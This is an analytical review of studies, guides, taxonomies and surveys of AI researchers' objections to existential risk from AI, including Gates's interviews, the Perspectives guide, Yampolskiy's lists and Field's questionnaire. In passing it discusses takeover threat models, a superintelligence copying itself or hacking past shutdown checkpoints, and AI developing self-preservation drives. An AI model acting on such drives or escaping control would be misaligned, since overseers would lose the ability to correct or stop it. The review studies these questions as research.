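Some of the summary figures also don't match the detailed results. In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of the 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. Their chart shows only ten, or 16 with the six who thought it would depend. They also list power concentration among the most frequent concerns, though it came up in six transcripts, compared with 18 and 17 for the two leading themes. They may have counted more broadly for the abstract, but the reasons people gave are more dependable than the totals.

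### Different questions, different people

In 2019, AI Impacts asked whether work on AI risk was worthwhile. In 2022, Gates asked whether and when AGI would come. McLean went on to ask what the first human-level AI would look like, and Field asked how AI would speed up AI research and what companies and governments should do about it. Field also described a scenario of rapid self-improvement to participants who hadn't read it. So the 2025 participants talked about speed and control partly because the interviewers asked about them.

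Gates and Field also chose their interviewees differently. Gates drew most of the 97 at random from conference submissions, while Field looked for people at leading companies or with work on self-improvement. Field's interviewees would probably have taken the subject more seriously than Gates's even in 2022. One of Field's PhD students doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all, and a professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. Differences in the interviewees and the questions could explain most of the contrast between the 2022 and 2025 results.

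There is some evidence that opinions also changed. One of Field's participants, who used to work at a leading AI company, said that people inside the companies remembered the arguments for doubt from two and four years earlier, and that "they just turned out to be false". This is one person's recollection, but Gleave's views changed between his two interviews. In 2019, he thought that an AI would have to outsmart all of humanity and would start without property or legal protection. He said he would worry more if civilization proved more fragile than he thought. When McLean interviewed him, he thought the world was vulnerable enough that an AI only as capable as himself could pose a serious risk if it was cheap to run and could copy itself. He still disliked long, abstract arguments.

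Shah's views changed less. In 2019, he was optimistic mainly because he expected gradual progress with visible warnings. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he thought that nobody had a very compelling argument either that AI would be dangerous by default or that it would be safe. In December 2025, when he led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he told Robert Wiblin that he still expected people to see problems coming, though he allowed for some risk when AI systems become powerful enough to take over.

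## The interactive guide built from the interviews

Interviewing reaches one researcher at a time, and Gates found it tiring. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates described looking for other people to train as interviewers but not getting anything firmly started. On 1 February 2023, Trötzmüller and Gates announced an interactive guide to the arguments, which they hoped would replicate the interview for someone reading alone. Trötzmüller wrote most of it, with guidance and some extra text from Gates, and built it with Michael Keenan, who led the work on the project's website.

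About half a year earlier, Trötzmüller had proposed a library of answers for skeptics. He and Gates now had far more objections than a reader would read in one article, so they split the material into short linked pages and showed each reader pages based on the reader's responses. They wrote for AI researchers but found the text "surprisingly accessible to a general audience", because the classical arguments need little knowledge of present-day AI.

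The guide has five chapters:

1. when generally capable AI systems will arrive
2. the alignment problem, summed up as "AI systems don't always do what we want"
3. instrumental incentives
4. threat models, or the ways in which AI might be dangerous
5. pursuing safety work

The guide's chapters roughly follow the order of Gates's interviews from the question about AGI onwards. They leave out the opening questions, about what excited and worried people in AI, so the guide starts with an argument.

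### One path through a chapter

One of the articles in the guide is about testing AI systems before deploying them. Testing was among the five common reasons that researchers gave Gates for rejecting the alignment problem argument. A reader with the same objection would go through the second chapter like this:

1. The reader reads the argument and marks that they disagree.
2. They pick testing from several possible objections.
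3. They open the article on testing, if they want to, and read the possible counterarguments.
4. They mark whether they find the counterargument plausible. They can also leave a comment, which other visitors can read at the end of the guide.
5. They return to the start of the chapter. The table of contents shows where they have agreed and disagreed, and they can move on to the next chapter whenever they like.

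Gates's reply to this objection in the Stanford talk depended on the instrumental incentives argument, which the article covers in its third chapter. If the second chapter uses that reply, readers have to judge it before they have read the case for its main premise. In an interview, Gates could introduce the argument whenever an objection called for it.

The guide also sends readers back to the same place whether they find the counterargument convincing or implausible. In an interview, Gates could have asked what was wrong with the counterargument and tried another. Readers of the guide can explain their objection only by writing a comment.

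### How tags became menu options

Trötzmüller and Gates wanted to cover the most common objections. They took most of the objections, and most of the counterarguments, directly from Gates's interviews. Those counterarguments therefore began as things Gates said to particular people in conversation, which may be why Trötzmüller later worried about their rigor.

They also changed some of the wording. The first chapter is about "generally capable AI systems" instead of AGI, a term Gates's team calls imprecise in *Interviews*. The short description of the second chapter is milder than the claim Gates put to interviewees, because it leaves out the danger and the word "exactly", which had invited the objection that perfect alignment isn't needed. Almost anyone who has used a computer will agree with the milder wording, but that doesn't mean they accept the original claim.

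Turning a tag into a menu option creates another problem, because the article behind the option has to answer everyone who picks it, whereas a tag only had to help Huang and Gates count. Two readers might both say that researchers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work, one because they trust companies and the other because they expect the technical problem to be easy. A reply about commercial pressure might persuade the first but not the second. In an interview, Gates could ask what the person meant, which an article can't do.

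Readers whose objection isn't on the menu can pick the nearest option and read a reply to something they don't believe, move on without giving a reason, or write a comment. In the first two cases, the record of their answers will be wrong or incomplete. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions about a new objection.

Many readers may hold an objection that the guide omits, even if each omitted objection is rare. Suppose the menu omits ten objections, each held by 3 percent of readers. If people hold them independently of one another, about 26 percent of readers (1 − 0.97¹⁰) hold at least one. Choosing the most common objections is a sensible way to keep a guide short, but it can leave out the strongest ones, since how often people raise an objection is weak evidence of how good it is.

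### The chapter with nothing to disagree with

The fourth chapter describes how AI might be dangerous and has no counterarguments. Trötzmüller and Gates meant it as a short interlude and said they might expand it.

The fourth chapter, on danger, gave readers no objections to choose from. This was unfortunate because some people accept Gates's predictions about how AI systems will behave but not the claim that this behavior is dangerous. If the chapter had offered objections, these readers could have accepted the predictions in the second or third chapter and rejected the claim of danger in the fourth.

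Several of the researchers' objections belong in the chapter on threat models. People who said that humans have alignment problems too, or that perfect alignment isn't needed, were arguing about how much damage a misaligned system could do. Those who thought misuse was the bigger problem were comparing one threat with another, and many of them could have agreed with everything in the second and third chapters. Gleave, one of the specialists, said much of his optimism came from the unexplained step from a superintelligent AI to a catastrophe. For readers who share that doubt, this chapter is the most important one in the guide.

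### The comparison with the average visitor

The last page shows readers a visual summary of their answers beside those of the average visitor. The guide could in principle show how many people found the reply to each objection plausible, which the interviews did not.

However, visitors' average answers are poor evidence of what AI researchers think. Unlike Gates's interviewees, visitors were self-selected, and they knew the subject from the title. Trötzmüller and Gates also released the guide first to effective altruists and people interested in alignment, to get feedback before a wider release, so the earliest answers came mostly from people likely to be sympathetic. A skeptical researcher who arrived later might have concluded that their opinion was unusual, although many of Gates's interviewees had shared it.

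In a comment on the day of the announcement, Peter Slattery suggested giving the results as percentages and showing how many people had completed the guide. The number of people affects how precise the percentages are. If 60 percent of 30 visitors agree with an argument, the usual margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, and with 3,000 visitors it is less than 2. Even an exact percentage would apply only to the kind of people who visit the guide.

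### The authors' doubts and the readers' comments

Gates liked how clear and comprehensive the guide was. Trötzmüller liked its look but thought some of the arguments needed to be more solid. In the version of *AI Safety Arguments* on the forum LessWrong, both were unsure whether the guide was the best way to talk to people. Readers choose from a few options and "then they get lots of text trying to counter their arguments", which might make some of them resist. Trötzmüller and Gates wondered whether this harm might outweigh the guide's benefits.

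The design makes that reaction more likely, because only readers who disagree get a list of objections with a rebuttal to each. Trötzmüller and Gates wrote that the goal was "not necessarily to convince" but to help readers understand their own perspective. Seeing the strongest objection would also serve that goal for readers who accept the alignment problem argument for a bad reason. According to the retrospective, Gates's wider aim was to encourage machine learning researchers to be more interested in alignment, and the guide's structure fits that aim better.

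Some evidence about irritation comes from the AI Safety Field Building Hub, another project by Gates, started in July 2022 with money from the FTX Future Fund. It piloted a survey in which AI researchers spent about five hours reading about AI safety and answering questions. Of the 28 who finished, eight seemed fairly or very interested in alignment afterwards, and two seemed actively aggravated. Gates thought this ratio was "not great" and wanted better numbers before going further. Two out of 28 is 7 percent, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 24 percent. Five hours of assigned reading is also much more demanding than a few short articles that a reader chooses.

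Readers' comments did little to settle the question. The announcement drew five comments on the EA Forum. Tsunayoshi reported an error message when trying to comment on the testing article, Gates replied twice, and Keenan fixed the fault within about two and a half hours. Slattery found the guide more engaging than other presentations of the arguments because it was interactive and let him compare his answers with other people's. No commenter disputed a counterargument or described being a skeptic whom the guide had annoyed.

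Slattery also suggested that advocates could send people to the guide, and that newcomers to AI safety could use it to learn the arguments. The same format could help safety researchers find the cruxes in their disagreements about research plans. Another suggestion was to have a panel of 100 randomly selected safety researchers answer the guide every year, to track how their opinions changed. Random selection would avoid the main problem with averaging visitors' answers, which is that visitors select themselves. But the panel would measure opinion among people who already work on the risk, and the guide was written for researchers who mostly didn't.

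Gates did not carry out an impact assessment of the hub, which had funded the guide. The measure Gates had in mind was the number of people who would not otherwise have become interested enough to do alignment research, and nobody can work that out from website clicks.

### Stampy

Trötzmüller and Gates gave the Stampy project permission to reuse their material. Stampy is an interactive collection of questions and answers about existential risk from AI, started by Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Its website, AISafety.info, had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft when it published *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*. Small teams of paid editors had spent two three-month periods improving the answers. The announcement does not mention the guide, so it is unclear how much of the guide's text, if any, the editors used.

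A collection that large is much more likely than a short menu to include a reader's objection. The team was also testing a chatbot, which could respond to objections that readers put in their own words. But people got lost among so many pages. One user complained that each question they opened added more boxes to the screen, and that they couldn't tell which question had led to which. The guide avoids this by returning readers to the start of the chapter after every article. Another reader thought newcomers would not understand the introduction to AISafety.info, which describes AI systems as increasingly capable without explaining what they can do.

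Both projects let people edit the text in Google Docs. Trötzmüller wrote the whole guide in one document, with headings to separate the pages and special code to define the structure, and a program he and Keenan had built turned it into a website. He offered the program to anyone who wanted to make a similar guide to longtermism, biosecurity or another subject. On AISafety.info, each answer has its own document, where visitors can leave corrections. This makes it easier for an expert to fix a weak answer, as long as someone still reads the suggestions. In March 2026, *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory of such groups, listed the chat server where people discuss the site's development as "very active".

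### The guide after Arkose

The hub was closing when the guide was published because its money from the FTX Future Fund was running out. Gates hoped to continue on a smaller scale under the name Arkose. Arkose became an organization, later run by Victoria Brook, that focused on conversations. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-on-one calls, averaging 37 minutes, with 311 machine learning professionals. Its staff introduced the risks, related safety research to each person's field and suggested next steps, which fixed web pages could not do for each reader.

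Arkose reported that 52 percent of these professionals gave feedback straight after the first call, and that 78 percent of those said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. The people who said so number about 126, or 41 percent of everyone Arkose spoke to. Those who gave no feedback may have been less impressed.

Arkose closed in 2025 after applying to all the major funders of this kind of work and several smaller ones, and it got little or no feedback from them. In a reply to a reader, Arkose guessed that funders may have feared that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety. Trötzmüller and Gates had similarly feared that the guide might provoke resistance.

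In its closing statement, Arkose said it expected its lists of papers and opportunities and its database of researchers to stay online, with less frequent updates, but it did not mention the guide. Brook's personal website has a copy of the page that introduces the interviews, and the guide is still listed there under the name "Perspectives". It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the guide.

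## Lists of objections compiled from published writing

Trötzmüller and Gates took most of their guide's objections from private conversations. Other authors have searched articles, books, blogs and podcasts for people who have worked out an argument and will defend it in public, whereas most of the researchers Gates interviewed gave a first reaction. Readers can also look up the original source, which they can't do with mostly anonymous transcripts.

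People who publish objections tend to have an audience and a strong opinion. Having other interests kept many of Gates's interviewees out of alignment research, but hardly anyone writes an article to say so. A compiler also can't ask the writers follow-up questions. And the number of articles that make a point may have little to do with how many people believe it.

### Sorting by subject and sorting by mistake

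In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, sorted 35 objections into six classes. He answered most of them in a few sentences each. He drew on earlier lists, including the one in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and believed his was the first taxonomy of objections to AI risk.

| Class | Number of objections | Examples |
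|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far off; something else is more important |
| Technical | 13 | People can always turn it off; an AI without a body can't hurt anyone |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do safety research yet; AI can't be made safe |
| Ethical | 4 | A superintelligence would be kind; smarter beings should win |
| Biased | 6 | Most AI researchers aren't worried; talking about the risk endangers funding |
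| Miscellaneous | 2 | Ordinary AI research will solve the problem; regulation will prevent it |

Yampolskiy left another 25 objections for later work. One of them, which Trötzmüller also heard, is that many smart people are already working on AI safety and will take care of it. Another is that important AI researchers would retaliate against someone who raised the subject, a fear people are more likely to admit to a friend than to publish.

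All of these classes except "biased" describe what an objection is about. "Biased" is a judgment of the objection, and some of the six objections in that class are not obviously biased. One of these is that many AI safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the risk. Yampolskiy replied that people don't have to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of biological weapons. But he also discounted the opinions of AI researchers who don't specialize in safety, comparing them to cement experts with opinions about where to put the emergency exits. He classed only the first argument as biased, although both dismiss an opinion because of the speaker's training.

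He also described six kinds of skeptic: people outside the field, AI researchers with the wrong expertise, professional skeptics, people who haven't read the literature, people who have met only weak or misunderstood versions of the arguments, and people whose income or reputation depends on AI. He had no category for someone who has read the best arguments and found a flaw. He thought it was "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best of that literature and remain unconvinced.

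Two years later, *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) covered many more sources and sorted the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Its headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", for the belief that there is plenty of time, "Negative Anthropocentricism", for the belief that certain abilities will always be uniquely human, and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry".

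Some of the sources for these lists are interviews, including Littman's conversation with jefftk and AI Impacts' conversation with Rohin Shah. Shah had said that if the AI safety field vanished, people would still notice failures and correct them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quoted this as an example of scholars who think the problem is trivial, under a heading about giving up and making assumptions of faith. But Shah worked on AI safety and still saw a real risk of extinction. His optimism depended on his forecast of gradual progress, which could turn out wrong without being an error in reasoning.

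### The case for treating objections as errors

Yampolskiy treated skepticism about AI risk as a problem to reduce. He argued that climate change denial had dangerously delayed action by governments, and that denial of AI risk could do the same with less time to recover. He compared a very rapid advance from human-level AI to far beyond it to a temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week. He noted that AI developers have an interest in denying risk, similar to that of the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. He also thought that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as manufacturers do, instead of leaving critics to prove the danger.

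His headings make him sound more dismissive of skeptics than he was. He called rejecting the risks of existing AI systems "pure denialism", but used the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence for its risks is weaker. He admitted that he would benefit if AI safety flourished, and suggested that juries of scientists from other fields judge the evidence. Some of the objections are plain mistakes, such as the belief that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous.

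The comparison with climate change works only if skeptics are rejecting a consensus, which is the difficulty Marshall raised about Trötzmüller's proposed library. The consensus Yampolskiy cited is mainly that of the AI safety community, which people usually join because they already take the risk seriously. He disputed skeptics' claim that most AI researchers weren't worried, but also replied that facts are not subject to a vote. That reply applies equally to a consensus of safety researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts whose questionnaire used Yampolskiy's classes, also makes the climate comparison.

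Sorting objections by the type of mistake they make assumes that they are all wrong and leaves no category for a sound one. This is a practical problem because some of the replies concede the point. Yampolskiy granted that there may be no obvious path from current AI to AGI, then answered that people therefore need all the time they can get to prepare. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answered the objection that there is no evidence a superintelligence would want to harm people by saying that there is no evidence either way, so even a small chance of extinction justifies precautions. Both replies are arguments about how to act under uncertainty. The skeptic may have judged the evidence correctly and disagree only about how much to do about a danger that is hard to estimate.

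Unlike the headings in Hilton's profile, the headings in these lists therefore don't distinguish objections that are misunderstandings from those that are still open.

### Stating an argument before judging it

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues observed that critics of AI risk made their case mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and that academics had rarely worked it out carefully. They wrote the three arguments they believed were most popular as numbered premises leading to a conclusion, then asked whether the premises were true. They warned that they were "less concerned with exegetic accuracy", so their reconstructions are plausible versions of critics' views rather than any one critic's position.

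The argument from human frailty is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed, carelessness or bad regulation. On this view, there are already good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce the risk from AI, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence takeover scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues found the last step weak, since people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubted that every AI catastrophe would require a human failing. Researchers working separately might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. A defender could call that a failure to coordinate, and so a human failing. But if every disaster counts as a human failing, advice to reduce human failings doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

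The checkpoints argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would need them to supply its resources, much as people need plants for oxygen.

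Swoboda and colleagues saw little promise in intervening after a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion and could copy itself or hack its way to what it needed. Their argument depends on that definition. Trötzmüller's interviewees who doubted that intelligence brings much power would ask how skill at planning turns into control of a power grid.

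Swoboda and colleagues saw a better chance to stop before building one, but that requires people to recognize the danger and cooperate. People may not use such chances. The paper points out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and employs one of the paper's authors. The argument as Swoboda and colleagues wrote it concludes only that people are able to prevent a catastrophe, and someone can accept that and still expect people to fail.

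Writing out premises lets readers see which one a person rejects. But the three arguments leave out long timelines and the expectation that researchers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work, both of which came up often in Gates's interviews.

AI Impacts arranged its list the other way around, starting from ten arguments for risk and giving one to three counterarguments to each, 20 in all. One argument for risk is that people dominate other animals because they are smarter, so a smarter "species" of AI would dominate people. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Another counterargument on the list, that corporations can also be powerful and pursue the wrong goals, resembles the objection Gates heard that humans have alignment problems too.

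For eight of the ten arguments for risk, AI Impacts named people who had discussed them favorably, but it named nobody who held any of the counterarguments. One reader thought the counterarguments were weak, "like you haven't really been talking to good critics", and disliked giving attention to criticisms that no one would stand by. The reader offered stronger ones, including a point much like Alex Turner's about how well language models understand people. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy usually named the critics, which at least shows that somebody holds those objections.

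Readers could vote on whether they found each argument for risk compelling, but could not vote on the counterarguments. The poll was also ambiguous. One of the organizers wanted to know what probability of catastrophe a person would give if they had seen only that argument, but thought a commenter had taken the question to be how much the argument raised their estimate. Someone whose estimate was already 90 percent would answer those two questions very differently.

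### Arguments from podcast guests

Business school researchers have since used language models to find where public arguments about AI diverge. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and others. Their revised paper of September 2026 covers the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Podcasts fall between articles and research interviews, since guests answer questions aloud but know the public is listening.

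The researchers had two language models separately break each guest's statements into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. It labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. Guests often leave part of an argument unstated, so the models filled in missing premises in 76 percent of the arguments. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

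Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared the arguments for opposing conclusions and looked for the basic disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. Claims about cause and effect made up 40 percent of these disagreements but 29 percent of the premises. Forecasts made up 26 percent of the disagreements and 11 percent of the premises, and facts 19 percent and 39 percent. Koçak and colleagues concluded that optimists and pessimists mostly agree about the present and disagree about how AI will develop and what will follow.

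The labels can be hard to assign. When the models compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, they found a disagreement over whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies also applies to disasters that nobody can recover from. They labeled this disagreement factual, but it could as easily be about a forecast or about causes. The figure for facts is probably also low because speakers state many background facts that nobody would dispute.

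The method has an advantage over sorting objections by the mistake they make. LeCun has argued that the desire for control comes from evolution, and that nobody has a reason to build it into a machine. In his 2021 list, Yampolskiy answered that research on the incentives of AI systems indicates such drives would appear anyway. Koçak and colleagues found LeCun's idea, that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, in six optimistic arguments. They contrasted it with the pessimists' view that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. They treated this as a disagreement about causes, which researchers can narrow with experiments, whereas they thought disagreements over values would need negotiation.

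### How the lists treat the distraction argument

The objection that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms shows how much a compiler's scheme matters.

| Compiler | Where the objection appears | How the compiler states it | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Under priorities | Biased algorithms, lost jobs and other current problems should come before a technology that may be decades away | None specific to it; he answers a similar objection by saying that safe superintelligence could help solve other problems |
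| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | Under "Something Else Takes Priority" | Current problems should come first, and worry about the long term may distract from misuse now | People can do both, and attention to one danger raises awareness of others |
| AI Impacts | Not among the 20 counterarguments | Not stated | None |
| Swoboda and colleagues | One of three main arguments | Talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harms | There is little evidence for most of this |
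| Koçak and colleagues | In their reasons for choosing topics | Critics call the focus on existential risk a diversion from nearer risks | None; they analyze jobs and relationships as well as existential risk |

AI Impacts had a reason to leave out the objection that public discussion of existential risk from AI lets companies avoid blame for what they do now. Its list covers counterarguments to the claim that AI is an existential risk, and someone can make this objection while believing that AI might kill everyone.

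Yampolskiy describes a claim about priorities, that present harms matter more or are more certain, while Swoboda and colleagues describe a claim about cause and effect, which requires different evidence to test. Swoboda and colleagues cited a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, the philosopher David Thorstad, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who regarded warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

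Swoboda and colleagues took from these critics four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: hype and investment grow, tech executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether the talk was causing it, and whether it distracted from present harms.

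Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Tech executives had dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing down risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also cited evidence that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while people talked more about extinction.

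Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they allowed that there might be some tradeoffs. Their evidence is strongest against the claim that concern about present harms has collapsed. It can't show how much more attention those harms would have received without the warnings of extinction, so a critic could still believe that the warnings slowed the growth of concern. Any one of the four effects would also be enough to cause some distraction.

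The reply that people can worry about both kinds of harm is also more convincing for the public than for individual researchers and donors. A newspaper reader can care about biased algorithms and extinction at once, but a researcher who spends five years on one can't spend them on the other, and a donor can't give the same money twice.

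## Surveys that put the objections to a larger group

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field, who later led the interviews about AI that builds AI, tried to count how many researchers hold each objection. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field turned objections from Gates's interviews into a questionnaire and emailed it to 1,090 people. He received 111 responses, a rate of about 10 percent.

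Most of the people Field wrote to had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers in ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that paid for his study. Gates had not mentioned AI safety in the invitation, but Field told people in the consent form that they would answer questions about AI safety concepts. He acknowledges that this may have made people who cared about the subject more likely to take part.

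### From a conversation to a questionnaire item

Field used 42 of Gates's transcripts. He had Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments, then rewrote the nine most common objections as statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He labeled each statement as a matter of priority, a technical matter or something else, using Yampolskiy's classes.

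Field's paper doesn't trace any statement back to a particular passage, but the computational neuroscientist's interview, whether or not it was among the 42, shows what is lost when an interview is turned into survey statements. The neuroscientist agreed with the alignment problem argument but put general AI 50 or more years away, partly because exponential growth can level off. Their main objection could probably be summarized as AGI being a long way off. Field's version is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The neuroscientist would probably have given it a 4 or a 5, and so might someone who thinks machines can never be intelligent. The rating wouldn't show the neuroscientist's reason or their agreement about alignment. The statement also combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so a person who expects AGI in 100 years could answer either way.

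In return, everyone responds to the same statement, so a questionnaire avoids the interviews' problem of objections that simply didn't come up.

Only five of Field's nine statements are objections. Three others are claims that someone worried about AI would be more likely to accept, such as that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI. Mixing the two kinds is good practice because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The ninth, that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration, is neither an objection nor a reply to one.

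The nine also leave out several common answers from the interviews, including that researchers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work, that humans have alignment problems too, and that misuse is the bigger problem. Some of Field's respondents brought up misuse anyway. Asked an open question about the top misconception, one wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another named slow harms to society, such as fake news and inequality.

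### What the respondents agreed with

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
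| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral consideration | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

No objection persuaded a majority of the 111 respondents. The usual margin of error for a sample that size is about nine percentage points either way, so the order of the four most popular objections could easily be due to chance.

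Field emphasized the 77 percent who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent called those risks overstated, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20 percent agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can take a danger seriously and still think other people exaggerate it. The statement about concern covers any kind of catastrophe, so a person worried only about engineered viruses could agree with it. In his results table, Field words it as "should consider catastrophic risks", which is even easier to accept.

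His definition of AGI also affects the answers. He asked people to think of systems better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. Some who thought such a system was too far off to worry about may have expected less capable but still dangerous systems much sooner.

The comparisons between groups depend on very few people. Field's chart of careers, labeled as covering all 111 respondents, gives 66.3 percent academics, 16.3 percent in industry, 9.3 percent safety researchers and 8.1 percent others. Those percentages fit 86 people, split 57, 14, 8 and 7. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, so the others may have left before giving their careers. All nine averages for safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that they come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers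 came from the fellowship, and seven from other institutions might have answered differently.

Some gaps are still too large to put down to chance. Safety researchers and academics were about 1.7 points apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and 1.6 on whether people can always turn AIs off. They were only about 0.4 points apart on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which could easily be chance. If these answers are typical, academics were more skeptical mainly because they were more confident that people could stop a machine with such a drive. The word "spontaneously" in the full statement may have narrowed the self-preservation gap, since many safety researchers think an AI would avoid shutdown because staying on helps with its task. Academics and people in industry didn't differ reliably on any statement.

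### Two worldviews, or a range of opinion

Field concluded that experts fall into two groups. In his account, people with the "AI as a controllable tool" view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner and to be less familiar with the safety literature. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and think researchers should be concerned.

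He found these groups by looking at which answers went together. For example, people who wanted AGI built soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, and people who wanted it never built rated it 1.8. He counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25 and passed the usual significance test. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, though some of his links were stronger.

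Linked answers could come from two camps, but also from researchers spread along a line from relaxed to worried, with many in the middle. The spread of the ratings gives some indication of which is more likely. The standard deviation would be 2 if half the respondents strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if they were spread evenly over all five options. The largest for any of Field's statements is 1.32. His data therefore rule out two camps at opposite ends of the scale, though there could still be two milder groups.

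*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under the risk of an AI catastrophe, already repeats the stronger reading. It cites Field for the claims that experts form "two polarized camps" and that disagreement about p(doom) comes partly from differing exposure to AI safety ideas.

### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

Field asked people how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The five options were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well".

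| AI safety term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival | 63% | 16% | 21% |
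| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field reported the percentages in the outer two columns, and the middle column is the remainder. He writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but his own figures contradict this. The 21 percent are those who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it. The true share is higher because some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the term without knowing more.

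People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Gates explained instrumental convergence to interviewees with the story of the one-page memo, without needing the name. In Field's survey, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge, so at least 14 percent agreed while knowing almost nothing about the term "instrumental convergence". Machine learning researchers don't know all the terms of their own field either. In Field's sample, 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data.

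Field suggested that some skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". His evidence is that people who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. If those percentages cover all 111 respondents, they represent about 4 of 26 people and 35 of 85.

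The seven safety researchers could account for much of this gap. Their average rating of 1.29 is so low that none of them can have agreed with the statement. If all seven knew the term, then 4 of the other 19 people who knew it (21 percent) agreed, and a gap as large as the one between 21 and 41 percent would arise by chance about one time in ten. The comparison for instrumental convergence is weaker even with the safety researchers included. Of those who knew that term, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others.

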